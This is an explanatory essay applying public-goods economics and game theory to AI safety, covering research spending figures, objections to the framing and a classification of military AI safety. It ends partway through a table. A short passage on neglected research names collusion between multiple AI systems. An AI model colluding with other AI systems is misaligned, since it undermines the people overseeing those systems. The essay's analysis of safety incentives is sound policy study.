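# Is AI Safety a Global Public Good, and What Follows for International Cooperation on Military AI?

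## What is a global public good, and why do states supply too little of it?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot withhold from people who did not pay. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. A global public good has both properties across borders. When smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s, every country could stop vaccinating against it, including those that had contributed nothing to the campaign. States tend to supply such goods late or in small amounts, because each country does best when the others pay. Economists developed this explanation by studying alliances, vaccines and pollution, and judging whether AI safety is a global public good requires the same analytical tools.

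### Rivalry and excludability

The modern definition of a public good combines two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to different economists. In 1954 Paul Samuelson described goods that are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Many people can enjoy the same symphony, but only one person can eat a given grain of rice. Five years later Richard Musgrave added *excludability*, which is whether people can be kept from using a good. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a street lamp can't keep its light from the neighbours. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give an international example of each in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

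| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A barrel of oil that one state pumps is no longer available to its neighbour. A satellite network can serve another user at almost no cost, but its operator can cut off anyone who stops paying. Fish that one fleet catches are, like oil, unavailable to others, but no state may close the high seas to other states' fleets. One country's enjoyment of a stable climate leaves no less of it for others, and nobody can keep a country from benefiting.

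Excludability depends on technology and law as much as on the good itself. Radio was once a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital broadcasters can block non-subscribers. A navy could probably keep foreign trawlers away from a high-seas fishery, but international law does not permit it, as the economist Scott Barrett notes in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A public good can therefore become a club good once its supplier has both the technical means and the legal right to exclude people.

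The concept is also narrower than everyday talk of "the public good". Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* treats human rights as a global public good on the ground that abuses distress people everywhere. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) objected that if distress were what counted, covering up a massacre would also supply the good, perhaps more cheaply than preventing it. The concept works best for outcomes that people already want, whatever their moral views, and cannot show which outcomes they ought to want.

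### How much is enough?

A buyer of bread goes on buying until one more loaf is worth no more than its price. A public good needs a different rule, because a single unit serves everybody at once, and its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition follows: a group should add units until

*MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC*

where *MB₁* is the marginal benefit to the first member (what one more unit is worth to it), *n* is the number of members, and *MC* is the marginal cost, the price of that extra unit. Supply below this level is *underprovision*.

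Suppose that ten states can each buy one unit of safety at a cost of 1, and that every unit, whoever buys it, is worth 0.3 to each of the ten. Each unit is then worth 3 to the group, a net gain of 2, so the group does best if all ten states buy. But a state that buys pays 1 and gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7 whatever the others do. If the other nine have bought, for example, the last state gains 2 if it buys and 2.7 if it doesn't. Every state faces the same incentive, so none buys, and each gains 0 instead of the 2 it would have gained if all had bought. Benefiting from what others buy without paying for it is called *free-riding*.

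That example assumes every unit brings the same benefit, which is unusual. Suppose instead that the first unit is worth 0.3 to each state and every further unit is worth 0.025 less than the one before. The ninth unit is then worth 0.1 to each state, or 1 to all ten together. That equals its cost, so the group should stop there. States acting separately would still supply nothing. In real cases they often supply a little, since the first steps may cost almost nothing. Barrett observes that a country cutting its own pollution usually finds some reductions so cheap that they pay for themselves at home. States make those reductions and stop when the next one would cost them more than they would gain from it themselves.

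Within a country, governments can remedy undersupply through coercion. They tax people to fund national defence and, if they must, conscript soldiers. No international body has such powers over states. The United Nations cannot levy a tax, and a government that dislikes a treaty can decline to join it. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret while it spread. This broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

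### When one state pays for everyone

If one of the ten states in the example values a unit at 1.2 instead of 0.3, perhaps because it is larger or more exposed, it will buy the unit on its own, paying 1 for a net gain of 0.2. The other nine states each gain 0.3 without paying.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group with such a member "privileged". By his test, a member will pay alone if its fraction of the group's total benefit exceeds the cost divided by that total. In the changed example, the total benefit of a unit is 3.9. The keen state's fraction is about 0.31 and the cost divided by the total is about 0.26, so the state buys. With ten equal states, each fraction was 0.10 and the cost divided by the total was 0.33, so no state would buy alone.

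Olson contrasted the privileged group with two others. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. The theory does not predict whether they will strike a bargain. A "latent" group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and its members will not act on their common interest without coercion or some private reward for those who help. Larger groups do worse because each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a subset willing to provide the good becomes harder to find, and organising takes more resources.

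The United States stood to gain so much from a polio vaccine that American money alone paid to develop two, and the whole world now uses both. No rich country stands to gain as much from vaccines against tropical diseases, so research on them has fallen short. No single European state would have found it worthwhile to build the particle accelerators at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, so several signed a treaty in 1953 and shared the cost.

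A privileged group still gets too little of the good. Suppose a second unit costs 1 and the keen state values it at 0.9. That state will not buy it because, like the other nine, it counts only its own benefit. Yet the unit would be worth 3.6 to the whole group, including 2.7 to the other nine.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO, whose members all benefit from deterring a common enemy. Each ally buys forces until another unit is worth no more *to that ally* than it costs, whereas Samuelson's condition uses the unit's total value to all the allies. The alliance therefore buys too little. Larger members also bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Suppose that Big Atlantis would maintain ten divisions alone and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, each is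 protected by fourteen divisions, more than it would pay for, so both start cutting. Little wants none of its own as long as Big has at least four, while Big stops cutting when the total reaches ten. Big ends up paying for all ten. If Little spends some of its savings on defence, the result is less extreme, but Big's share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefit.

The evidence was defence spending by fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7. The correlation between the countries' rankings by economic size and by percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate of spending, 7.7 per cent. Excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.73. This is still a weak test, because it covers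 only one year and a few countries, and the United States had military commitments far beyond the alliance that would have raised its spending anyway.

Portugal was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the troops it raised for that war could add to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that such purely national benefits reduce underprovision, because a state will pay for forces that serve its own interests, and its allies benefit as a by-product. They also drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may field larger forces in total than close allies, since each is also arming with the other in mind, though they will coordinate those forces less well.

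### The sum, the smallest and the largest contribution

So far we have assumed that each unit of a contribution counts the same no matter who supplies it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that this is only one possibility. The level of a good may equal the sum of all contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest. If three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the level is 16 under the first rule, 2 under the second and 9 under the third.

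| How efforts combine | Level of the good | If the state at 2 adds one | If the state at 5 adds one | If the state at 9 adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link (the smallest) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best effort (the largest) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Cuts in greenhouse gases are a total-effort good, because a tonne cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in any other. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others. A discovery such as a vaccine is a best-effort good. Once the most successful laboratory has found it, other laboratories' work on it adds nothing to what the world knows.

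These rules change how strongly states are tempted to free-ride. A state that contributes less to a total-effort good loses only its own small addition and still benefits from everyone else's. With a weakest-link good, a state that contributes less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on their contributions. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is therefore milder for weakest-link goods than for total-effort goods. It is worse for best-effort goods, because only the largest contribution counts. Every state but one has reason to contribute nothing, and the remaining state provides only as much as suits its own interests. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in an experiment where players contributed in turn under each rule, and the results strongly confirmed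 the predicted ordering.

Undersupply may be milder in a weakest-link case, but it can still be serious. If the state at 2 wants no higher level, or cannot afford one, anything the others spend above 2 is wasted. They can cut their own effort to 2 or pay for the weakest state to do more, which is often the better use of their money. Neither option helps in a best-effort case, where support should go to the leading state.

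### Three games

A state's choice depends on how efforts combine to produce the good, and also on the costs, the benefits and what the state expects others to do. Game theory describes that choice. In the tables that follow, State A's payoff comes before the comma and State B's after it.

The ten-state example is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose there are only two states, and a unit of safety costs the state that buys it 1 and is worth 0.6 to each state.

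| Prisoner's dilemma | B buys | B does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| **A does not buy** | 0.6, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 0.4 if it does not buy, and the same goes for B. So neither buys and both get zero, although both would prefer the 0.2 each would get if both bought. Each would gain by breaking a promise to buy, so a promise helps only if something makes breaking it worse than keeping it. Two states may be able to arrange this fairly easily. In his Task Force chapter, Barrett gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes, where each can promise to cut its pollution for as long as the other does. The threat to stop is believable because neither wants to keep cutting pollution alone. The threat weakens as the number of countries grows, because those that stop supplying the good to punish one cheat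 also hurt themselves and each other.

In an *assurance game*, two states produce the good only if both act. Suppose acting lowers a state's payoff by 1 and the good raises each state's payoff by 3.

| Assurance game | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A does not act** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A no longer gains by cheating, because if B acts, A gets 2 by acting and nothing by holding back. But a state that acts alone loses 1, so each may hold back if it doubts that the other will act. Both acting and both waiting are therefore stable outcomes. With these payoffs, A should act if it thinks B is at least one-third likely to do so. If ten states must all act, A needs at least a one-third chance that all nine others will. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine must be about 89 per cent likely to act. Many weakest-link goods have this fragile structure.

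Barrett treats smallpox eradication as a coordination problem. While the disease persisted abroad, a poor country might not find it worthwhile to eliminate it at home. Once every other country had eliminated it, the last one would save all its future vaccination costs by doing the same. Estimates in Barrett's chapter put the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, $150 million of it to the United States, against a total of $98 million in international assistance. American savings alone would have repaid that assistance within a year, which on paper made this a privileged group, one in which a single member gains enough to fund the good alone. Yet voluntary contributions were meagre and the campaign nearly failed, because some of the countries where smallpox lingered could not afford to finish the job and no donor was eager to pay for what another might fund.

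A *coordination game* concerns which rule to follow, not whether to pay. Two states choose between standards, and gain only if they choose alike.

| Coordination game | B picks standard X | B picks standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks standard X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks standard Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike the assurance game, where a state can safely wait, this game has no safe option, but it also gives states no reason to cheat. Nobody has to force pilots on international routes to speak a language that the control tower understands. Gibraltar chose to change the side of the road it drove on in 1929, to match Spain, and Sweden chose to change in 1967. However, states can all settle on Y even though they would all prefer X. No state will then switch by itself, so an international body can help just by getting them to move together.

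### Which goods need enforcement?

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett combined these strands into five kinds of global public good. He kept the three rules for combining efforts and added *mutual restraint*, which states supply by not doing something, and *coordination*, which they supply by all doing the same thing. He also judged whether agreements to supply each kind are hard to enforce, in a table reproduced in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn 2016).

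| Kind of good | Example | Is enforcement a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Total effort | Slowing climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | No, but enough states must take part |

The entry for best-effort goods is compatible with Hirshleifer's result that groups underprovide these goods most, because Barrett and Hirshleifer address different questions. Barrett considers an asteroid on course for Earth, where at least one country would gain far more than the cost of deflecting it and would act without being compelled. Hirshleifer compares what a group gets with what would be best for the group, and a lone supplier provides too little because it ignores the benefit to others.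 Also, if two states could each profitably build the deflector, each would prefer that the other did. Anomaly notes that such goods can be undersupplied for this reason even when several countries could afford them. Enforcement does not solve this problem, but an agreement about who pays may.

Mutual restraint costs no money, so states have no bill to divide, but a state that breaks ranks while the others hold back may gain a great deal, which is again the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's main example shows that states can sometimes sustain restraint without a formal enforcer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting an opponent that had none. Barrett attributes this to a taboo, because a government that broke it would lose standing abroad and might end the restraint from which it also benefits. Such a norm works only while governments expect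 others to observe it, and only if everyone can recognise a violation, as they easily can with a nuclear explosion.

The five kinds overlap, since three of them describe how contributions add up and two describe what states must do. Barrett lists protecting the ozone layer under total effort in his table. In his Task Force chapter he uses it as an example of gain through mutual restraint, because countries protected the layer by giving up chemicals they would have liked to keep using. Both descriptions are right, but the label matters less than the incentives. Most goods have several parts, and a good may need money for one part, a common rule for another and a way to catch cheats for a third.

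## Is AI safety a global public good?

The answer depends on what "AI safety" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. One meaning is *knowledge*: methods for making AI systems follow instructions, tests that reveal dangerous abilities, and findings about how systems fail. Another is *conduct*, the precautions a developer or user takes, such as testing a model for an extra month before releasing it. A third is an *outcome*, a low risk that AI will cause harm across borders. Better knowledge makes safer conduct possible, and safer conduct lowers the risk, but the costs and benefits of each fall on different people. The outcome best fits the definition of a global public good.

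### Knowledge, conduct and outcome

Suppose that safeguards on an AI model stop a terrorist group from using it to design a contagious virus. Every country escapes the epidemic. This protection is non-excludable, because it covers even countries that spent nothing on AI safety, and non-rival, because one country's escape takes nothing away from another's. This is true only when the harm prevented would have crossed borders. If a bank's lending software treats applicants unfairly, the harm falls on those applicants, and foreign governments gain little when the bank fixes the software.

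Knowledge is also non-rival, since a test that works for one laboratory works just as well for the next. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point about inventions in 1962. *Position* (2025), which proposes that AI companies release small versions of their models for outsiders to study, applies it to AI, arguing that because others can copy an idea, private firms invest less in ideas than would be best for society. But a firm can prevent copying by keeping its ideas secret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable models are now the least transparent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Those details concern how companies build models rather than how they make them safe, but a company that can hide them can presumably hide its safety methods too. Safety knowledge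 that stays inside a company or an alliance is a club good, meaning that it is non-rival but closed to outsiders.

Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, because AI researchers have traditionally published openly and techniques spread. That seems plausible for general methods, but less so for the results of a company's tests on its own unreleased model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Published knowledge is also more useful to some than to others, because applying it takes computing power and skilled staff, which are rival and excludable.

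Conduct is different again, because a month of testing occupies engineers and chips that the company could have used for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) analyses this choice as a division of computing power among safety research, capability research and services for customers. The company bears the full cost of a precaution but receives only part of the benefit. If a precaution costs the company $10 million, saves it $6 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and spares outsiders $9 million of harm, the total benefit is $15 million. The precaution is worth taking, but the company would lose $4 million by taking it. If the precaution saved the company $11 million instead, the company would take it even without considering outsiders.

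| Meaning of "AI safety" | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | No | Yes while secret, no once published | Club good or public good |
| **Conduct** | Yes, it uses staff and chips | Partly: the developer and its customers get some of the benefit | Private activity that also affects outsiders |
| **Outcome** | No | No, if the harm would cross borders | Global public good |

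### How the claim developed

Writers who have linked AI to global public goods have had different goods in mind. In 2016 Wulfsohn applied Barrett's five kinds of good to "friendly AI", defined as safe superintelligent AI that its owners deploy for the benefit of humanity. Achieving this requires someone to solve the technical problem of controlling such a system, which Wulfsohn classed as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence. If there were no race, some government would probably make a serious attempt to solve it in its own interest. Whoever controls the system must also not keep the benefits for one country or faction. Wulfsohn classed this as mutual restraint, which is harder to secure. The analysis assumed that governments would lead development, although companies led it then and still do.

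The idea began to appear in international statements in 2024. That July, Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues released the working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, and the shared good is the ability to govern AI, meaning the knowledge and practices that countries can learn from one another.

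In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. It argues that states must recognise safety as a global public good because the risks are global. This reasoning holds for the outcome of safety, since a global risk threatens everyone whether or not they have paid to reduce it. But it doesn't establish that states will supply too little safety, because a state with enough at stake might pay for it alone. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They also called for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research and development spending. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a version that sets the target at a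 third.

The same month, 21 scientists and policy specialists signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) during the UN General Assembly. Blomquist and colleagues read it mainly as a claim about scientific knowledge. The declaration calls for scientific cooperation, but its item headed "Fostering AI as a global public good" concerns AI systems and what they can do for health and education. That claim is weaker than the one from Venice because access to AI systems can be denied. A company can close a customer's account, and a government can restrict exports, as the United States moved to do in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part in the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the declaration, so he presumably saw no conflict between the two claims.

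The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI also published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. The body described pooling scientific knowledge as joint investment in a global public good, in a passage that Blomquist and colleagues quote. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards and a fund to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI. A government could accept all of these and still refuse the limits on dangerous models that the Venice scientists wanted.

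### The case made by Blomquist and colleagues

The fullest treatment of the question came in March 2025 from Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from institutions that include Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that a company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost but can't capture all the benefit, so it does too little. States have the same reason to hold back. They also face a prisoner's dilemma, because each fears that while it spends money on safety, its competitor will spend the same money on offensive AI or economic advantage. They conclude that coordination can serve national interests as well as global ones, and that governments have grounds for spending public money on safety.

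They separate the core good from the tools that supply it. Safe and controllable AI can benefit everyone even if a particular tool, such as a testing method, is secret or needs scarce experts. They sort goods and tools into three layers. The technical layer contains the reliability of AI systems, shared tests, and safety protocols. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding, and the institutional layer contains rules and plans for responding to accidents. The technical layer blurs their distinction between goods and tools because it combines an outcome, reliability, with some of the knowledge used to achieve it.

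They also ask how contributions combine. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would be a best-effort good. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any country could endanger the rest. They class common standards for assessing AI as a total-effort good, because developers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. This example is less convincing, because if developers can escape by moving, the laxest country determines how well the standards work, which makes them another weakest-link good. Where nobody gains by departing from a standard, it is a coordination good.

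Great powers may form a privileged group, in Olson's sense, and supply some safety for their own reasons, for instance by enforcing standards that suit them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if they do this without consulting each other, they may compete harder and lose some of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also doubt that cooperation has to start globally. Nuclear safety grew out of national regulation. The Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States first and only later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path. This precedent is less reassuring for AI harms that could spread globally before any regulator had learned from a smaller accident.

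The paper recommends no specific policies. It ends with a research agenda that includes the open question of how far calling something a global public good has ever led anyone to act. This gap is important because much of the case for the framing rests on its power to motivate governments. The paper also raises four reservations. The framing may weaken the accountability of leading developers, burden poorer countries and discourage private research. The fourth reservation is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, which gives states a reason not to share it.

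### Is the world supplying too little?

Published research is the easiest AI safety work to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a different set of venues and found a similar rise, from 34 papers (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025.

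Companies give safety a larger share of their published work than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 20 per cent of corporate papers (255 of 1,272) and 14 per cent of academic ones (438 of 3,140). These shares are not comparable with the conference figures, because they cover only generative AI and count reliability along with safety.

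The measured share of safety research depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* also counted papers on AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as discrimination, and found 1,213 of them in 2025. Counting them as safety research would roughly double the 2025 share. Companies can also describe work on capabilities as safety, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing", and they can do safety research that they never publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns at the outset that its count is accurate but has a doubtful connection to what it is supposed to measure.

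The figures usually cited for spending on AI safety are promises and targets rather than actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to making superintelligent AI safe. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's total computing power as the company buys more. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

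Even an exact figure for safety's share would not settle whether the world has too little safety research. By Samuelson's condition, supply is too low if the next safety project costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to the world, whether safety's share is 3 per cent or 30. If nobody has a promising idea for the next project, even 3 per cent may be enough. The figures do show that safety research has grown quickly without a treaty to fund it, so free-riding has not prevented it altogether.

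Gaps in the research are better evidence. Theory predicts them where one firm would find it hardest to capture the benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, since it has large upfront costs and its results help competitors. The corporate papers in *Real-World Gaps* mostly concern testing and alignment (making a model behave as intended), which also help to sell a product, and few cover risks that appear after release. The safety of many AI systems together, including collusion between them and failures that several share, is also neglected. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics and found only six on this theme. No developer has much reason to study how its model interacts with other developers' models. This pattern fits the theory,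 though companies may well study their released models in private, and six papers in one review is thin evidence about a whole field.

### Free-riding or disagreement about the risk?

A state may neglect safety because it hopes others will pay, or because it thinks the danger is small. In the earlier example of ten states, where a unit of safety costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of them, a state that refuses to buy is free-riding. But if each state believes a unit is worth only 0.05 to it, the total value to the group is 0.5, less than the cost. By their own estimates, the states are right to buy nothing. They may be wrong about the risk, but an agreement that prevents free-riding would not help.

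One way to tell the two cases apart would be to offer every state a binding deal that requires all of them to contribute. Free-riders would accept, because each gains 2 when all ten contribute. States that doubt the risk would refuse, because each expects to contribute 1 and get back 0.5. No one has made such an offer, and a state's ordinary behaviour rarely reveals why it doesn't contribute. During Donald Trump's second term, the US government revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety. A government might do that because it dismissed the risk, or because it took the risk seriously but feared falling behind China.

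Some writers emphasise incentives. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that failures of coordination can block collective action even when everyone agrees about the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety measures and progress in AI, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures. A state might adopt safety measures if it trusted others to do the same. The papers reviewed in *Bridging the Gap* that discuss racing mostly agree that competition undermines precautions, and they differ mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. But people who write about collective action in AI are more likely than most to believe that the problem is worth acting on, so their agreement is little evidence of what governments think.

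Both causes probably contribute, and their relative importance depends on the harm. For familiar harms such as fraud or fake sexual images, victims can be counted, and the main obstacle is that the harm falls on people other than the companies involved. Disagreement matters more for catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no record of accidents from which to estimate how likely they are. The two causes also reinforce each other here, because research that would narrow the disagreement is itself a public good, and a government that doubts the risk has little reason to fund it.

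### Objections to the framing

Companies already have good reasons to make AI safe, since customers want reliable products and companies fear lawsuits and scandals. Some people therefore doubt that governments have much of a problem to solve. The large share of safety work in corporate research supports this view, as does Olson and Zeckhauser's finding about NATO that underprovision is smaller when contributors gain something for themselves. But private incentives work best when the buyer suffers from a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread widely, appear late or are hard to trace. Liability does little to make a company guard against a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. A victim abroad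 may also never find out which model was involved. Rules that require more precautions can partly make up for these weak incentives, though in a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), companies offset part of the extra safety by racing faster.

Another worry, raised by Blomquist and colleagues, is that calling safety a global good could spread responsibility so widely that nobody takes it. A few companies and states create most of the risk from advanced AI, so it seems natural to hold them responsible. Economists could also describe this risk as pollution that a few developers impose on everyone else, and the obvious remedy would then be to make those developers stop or pay. The two descriptions are compatible. The concept of a public good identifies who benefits, and Samuelson's condition gives the amount to supply, but neither determines who should pay. The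 Venice scientists called safety a global public good and still said developers should have to show that an advanced system was safe before deploying it. The danger is more political than logical, because a government that wants to avoid regulating its own companies may find it convenient to talk about shared responsibility.

Poorer countries have reason to be wary of calling AI safety a global public good. Critics of climate diplomacy have argued that talk of a common good led to uniform duties for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. Blomquist and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where a few wealthy states could write safety rules that slow development elsewhere. They also cite Nivedita Saksena's criticism that the public-goods approach to COVID-19 vaccines concentrates on correcting markets and neglects unequal access. Optimists reply that safe AI will eventually make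 every economy richer, but Blomquist and colleagues think that governments of developing countries can't rely on that promise and ignore present inequalities.

Climate negotiators answered a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which requires more of some countries than of others. An AI agreement could do the same by applying its strictest rules to the developers of the most advanced models, few of whom are in poor countries. Where safety depends on the weakest link, rich states would also benefit from paying for monitoring in countries that can't afford it. These measures would not settle who decides what counts as safety, and research that is free for all to use can still neglect the harms that some people most want to prevent. *Whose Safety?* found 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at four machine-learning venues, only 30 of which focused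 on race.

Finally, the framing might reduce private investment. If governments expect companies to give their safety discoveries away, companies may make fewer of them and wait for someone else's. Blomquist and colleagues take this seriously, and Arrow identified the same problem for all inventions. It is less serious for discoveries that bring little competitive advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. Some disclosure is also cheap. *Position* estimates that releasing a small version of a model would cost a company one extra training run. For expensive research that would help competitors as much as the company that paid for it, a duty to share would probably reduce investment unless public money covered some of the cost.

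## Which parts of military AI safety protect other states too?

Defence is a public good within the state that pays for it. An air force protects every resident, including those who pay no tax, but people across the border may see it as a threat. The safety of military AI (AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, command, logistics or weapons) can likewise benefit one state and threaten others. For example, making a guided missile less likely to go astray helps its owner but may harm the owner's enemies.

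Samuelson's condition still applies, but some of the benefits are now negative. Suppose State A can pay 1 to make its missiles more accurate. The improvement is worth 3 to A and leaves its rival, State B, worse off by 4. The sum of the benefits is 3 − 4 = −1, so the two states together would lose even if the improvement were free. A still buys it because its own net gain is 2. If B does the same, each state pays 1, gains 3 and loses 4, which leaves both 2 worse off than before, so states supply too much of this kind of safety.

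Now suppose A can pay 1 to stop its early-warning software from mistaking an airliner for an attack. Neither state wants an accidental war, so the repair is worth 0.6 to each. These are the same numbers as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and again the repair is worth its cost to the two states together but not to A alone. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether a rival would pay for the improvement. B might help pay to make A's early warning more reliable, but it would not pay to improve the aim of A's weapons.

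### Why armed forces already pay for some safety

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on radar. It can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no reply to its electronic identification request, probably because the jet's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they trusted the computer's classification.

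Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's plane. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout, so the Patriots mainly endangered coalition aircraft. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more control for operators.

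The United States and its closest ally bore these losses themselves, so they wanted a safer Patriot even without a treaty. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, reflected the same interest. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive's guidelines aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive listed coding errors, enemy hacking and poor interaction between people and machines among the causes of such failures.

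Such improvements do not always benefit an enemy. A Patriot crew that waits longer before firing will spare some friendly aircraft and some hostile ones, whereas better identification spares only the friendly ones and may make the crew readier to shoot at the rest. Armed forces will usually prefer better identification if they can get it, because it does not slow them down.

They may also buy less reliability than they want, because they can't easily judge it before a war. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A buyer who can't tell a dependable system from one that is only advertised as dependable has little reason to pay extra for dependability. But this problem hurts the buyer, and a state can reduce it at home with better tests.

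### Nine parts of military AI safety

Some of what people call military AI safety helps only the state that adopts it, while some helps nearly everyone. Blomquist and colleagues list a low risk of world-scale war among the established global public goods, along with a stable climate. AI safety measures that lower this risk therefore have the strongest claim to be global public goods, regardless of how much they benefit the state that funds them.

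| Part of military AI safety | Who else benefits? | What the owner gains by itself | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability in battle** | Allies; rivals often lose | Much: weapons that work and fewer deaths from friendly fire | Public good within the state, club good within an alliance |
| **Protection of civilians on the other side** | Those civilians and their state | Some: reputation, legal safety, fewer wasted strikes | Benefit to particular outsiders; a rule that all armies keep is mutual restraint |
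| **Avoidance of accidental escalation** | The rival and its neighbours, and everyone if the war would spread | Much: no war that it did not choose | Total-effort good, close to weakest-link if one state is far more careless |
| **Safe use of AI in nuclear command** | Everyone | Very much | Global public good that depends on mutual restraint |
| **Prevention of theft and spread** | Everyone except the thief or buyer | Much from preventing theft, less from refusing to sell | Weakest-link good |
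| **Control over advanced systems** | Everyone, if a failure could spread | Much, if the state believes in the danger | Weakest-link good |
| **Testing methods** | Anyone able to obtain and use them | Much | Club good while secret, public good once published |
| **Rules on human control** | Civilians and opposing forces | Some: clearer responsibility and fewer errors, at a cost in speed | Mutual restraint |
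| **Common signals and crisis channels** | Every state that uses them | Nothing unless others use them too | Coordination good |

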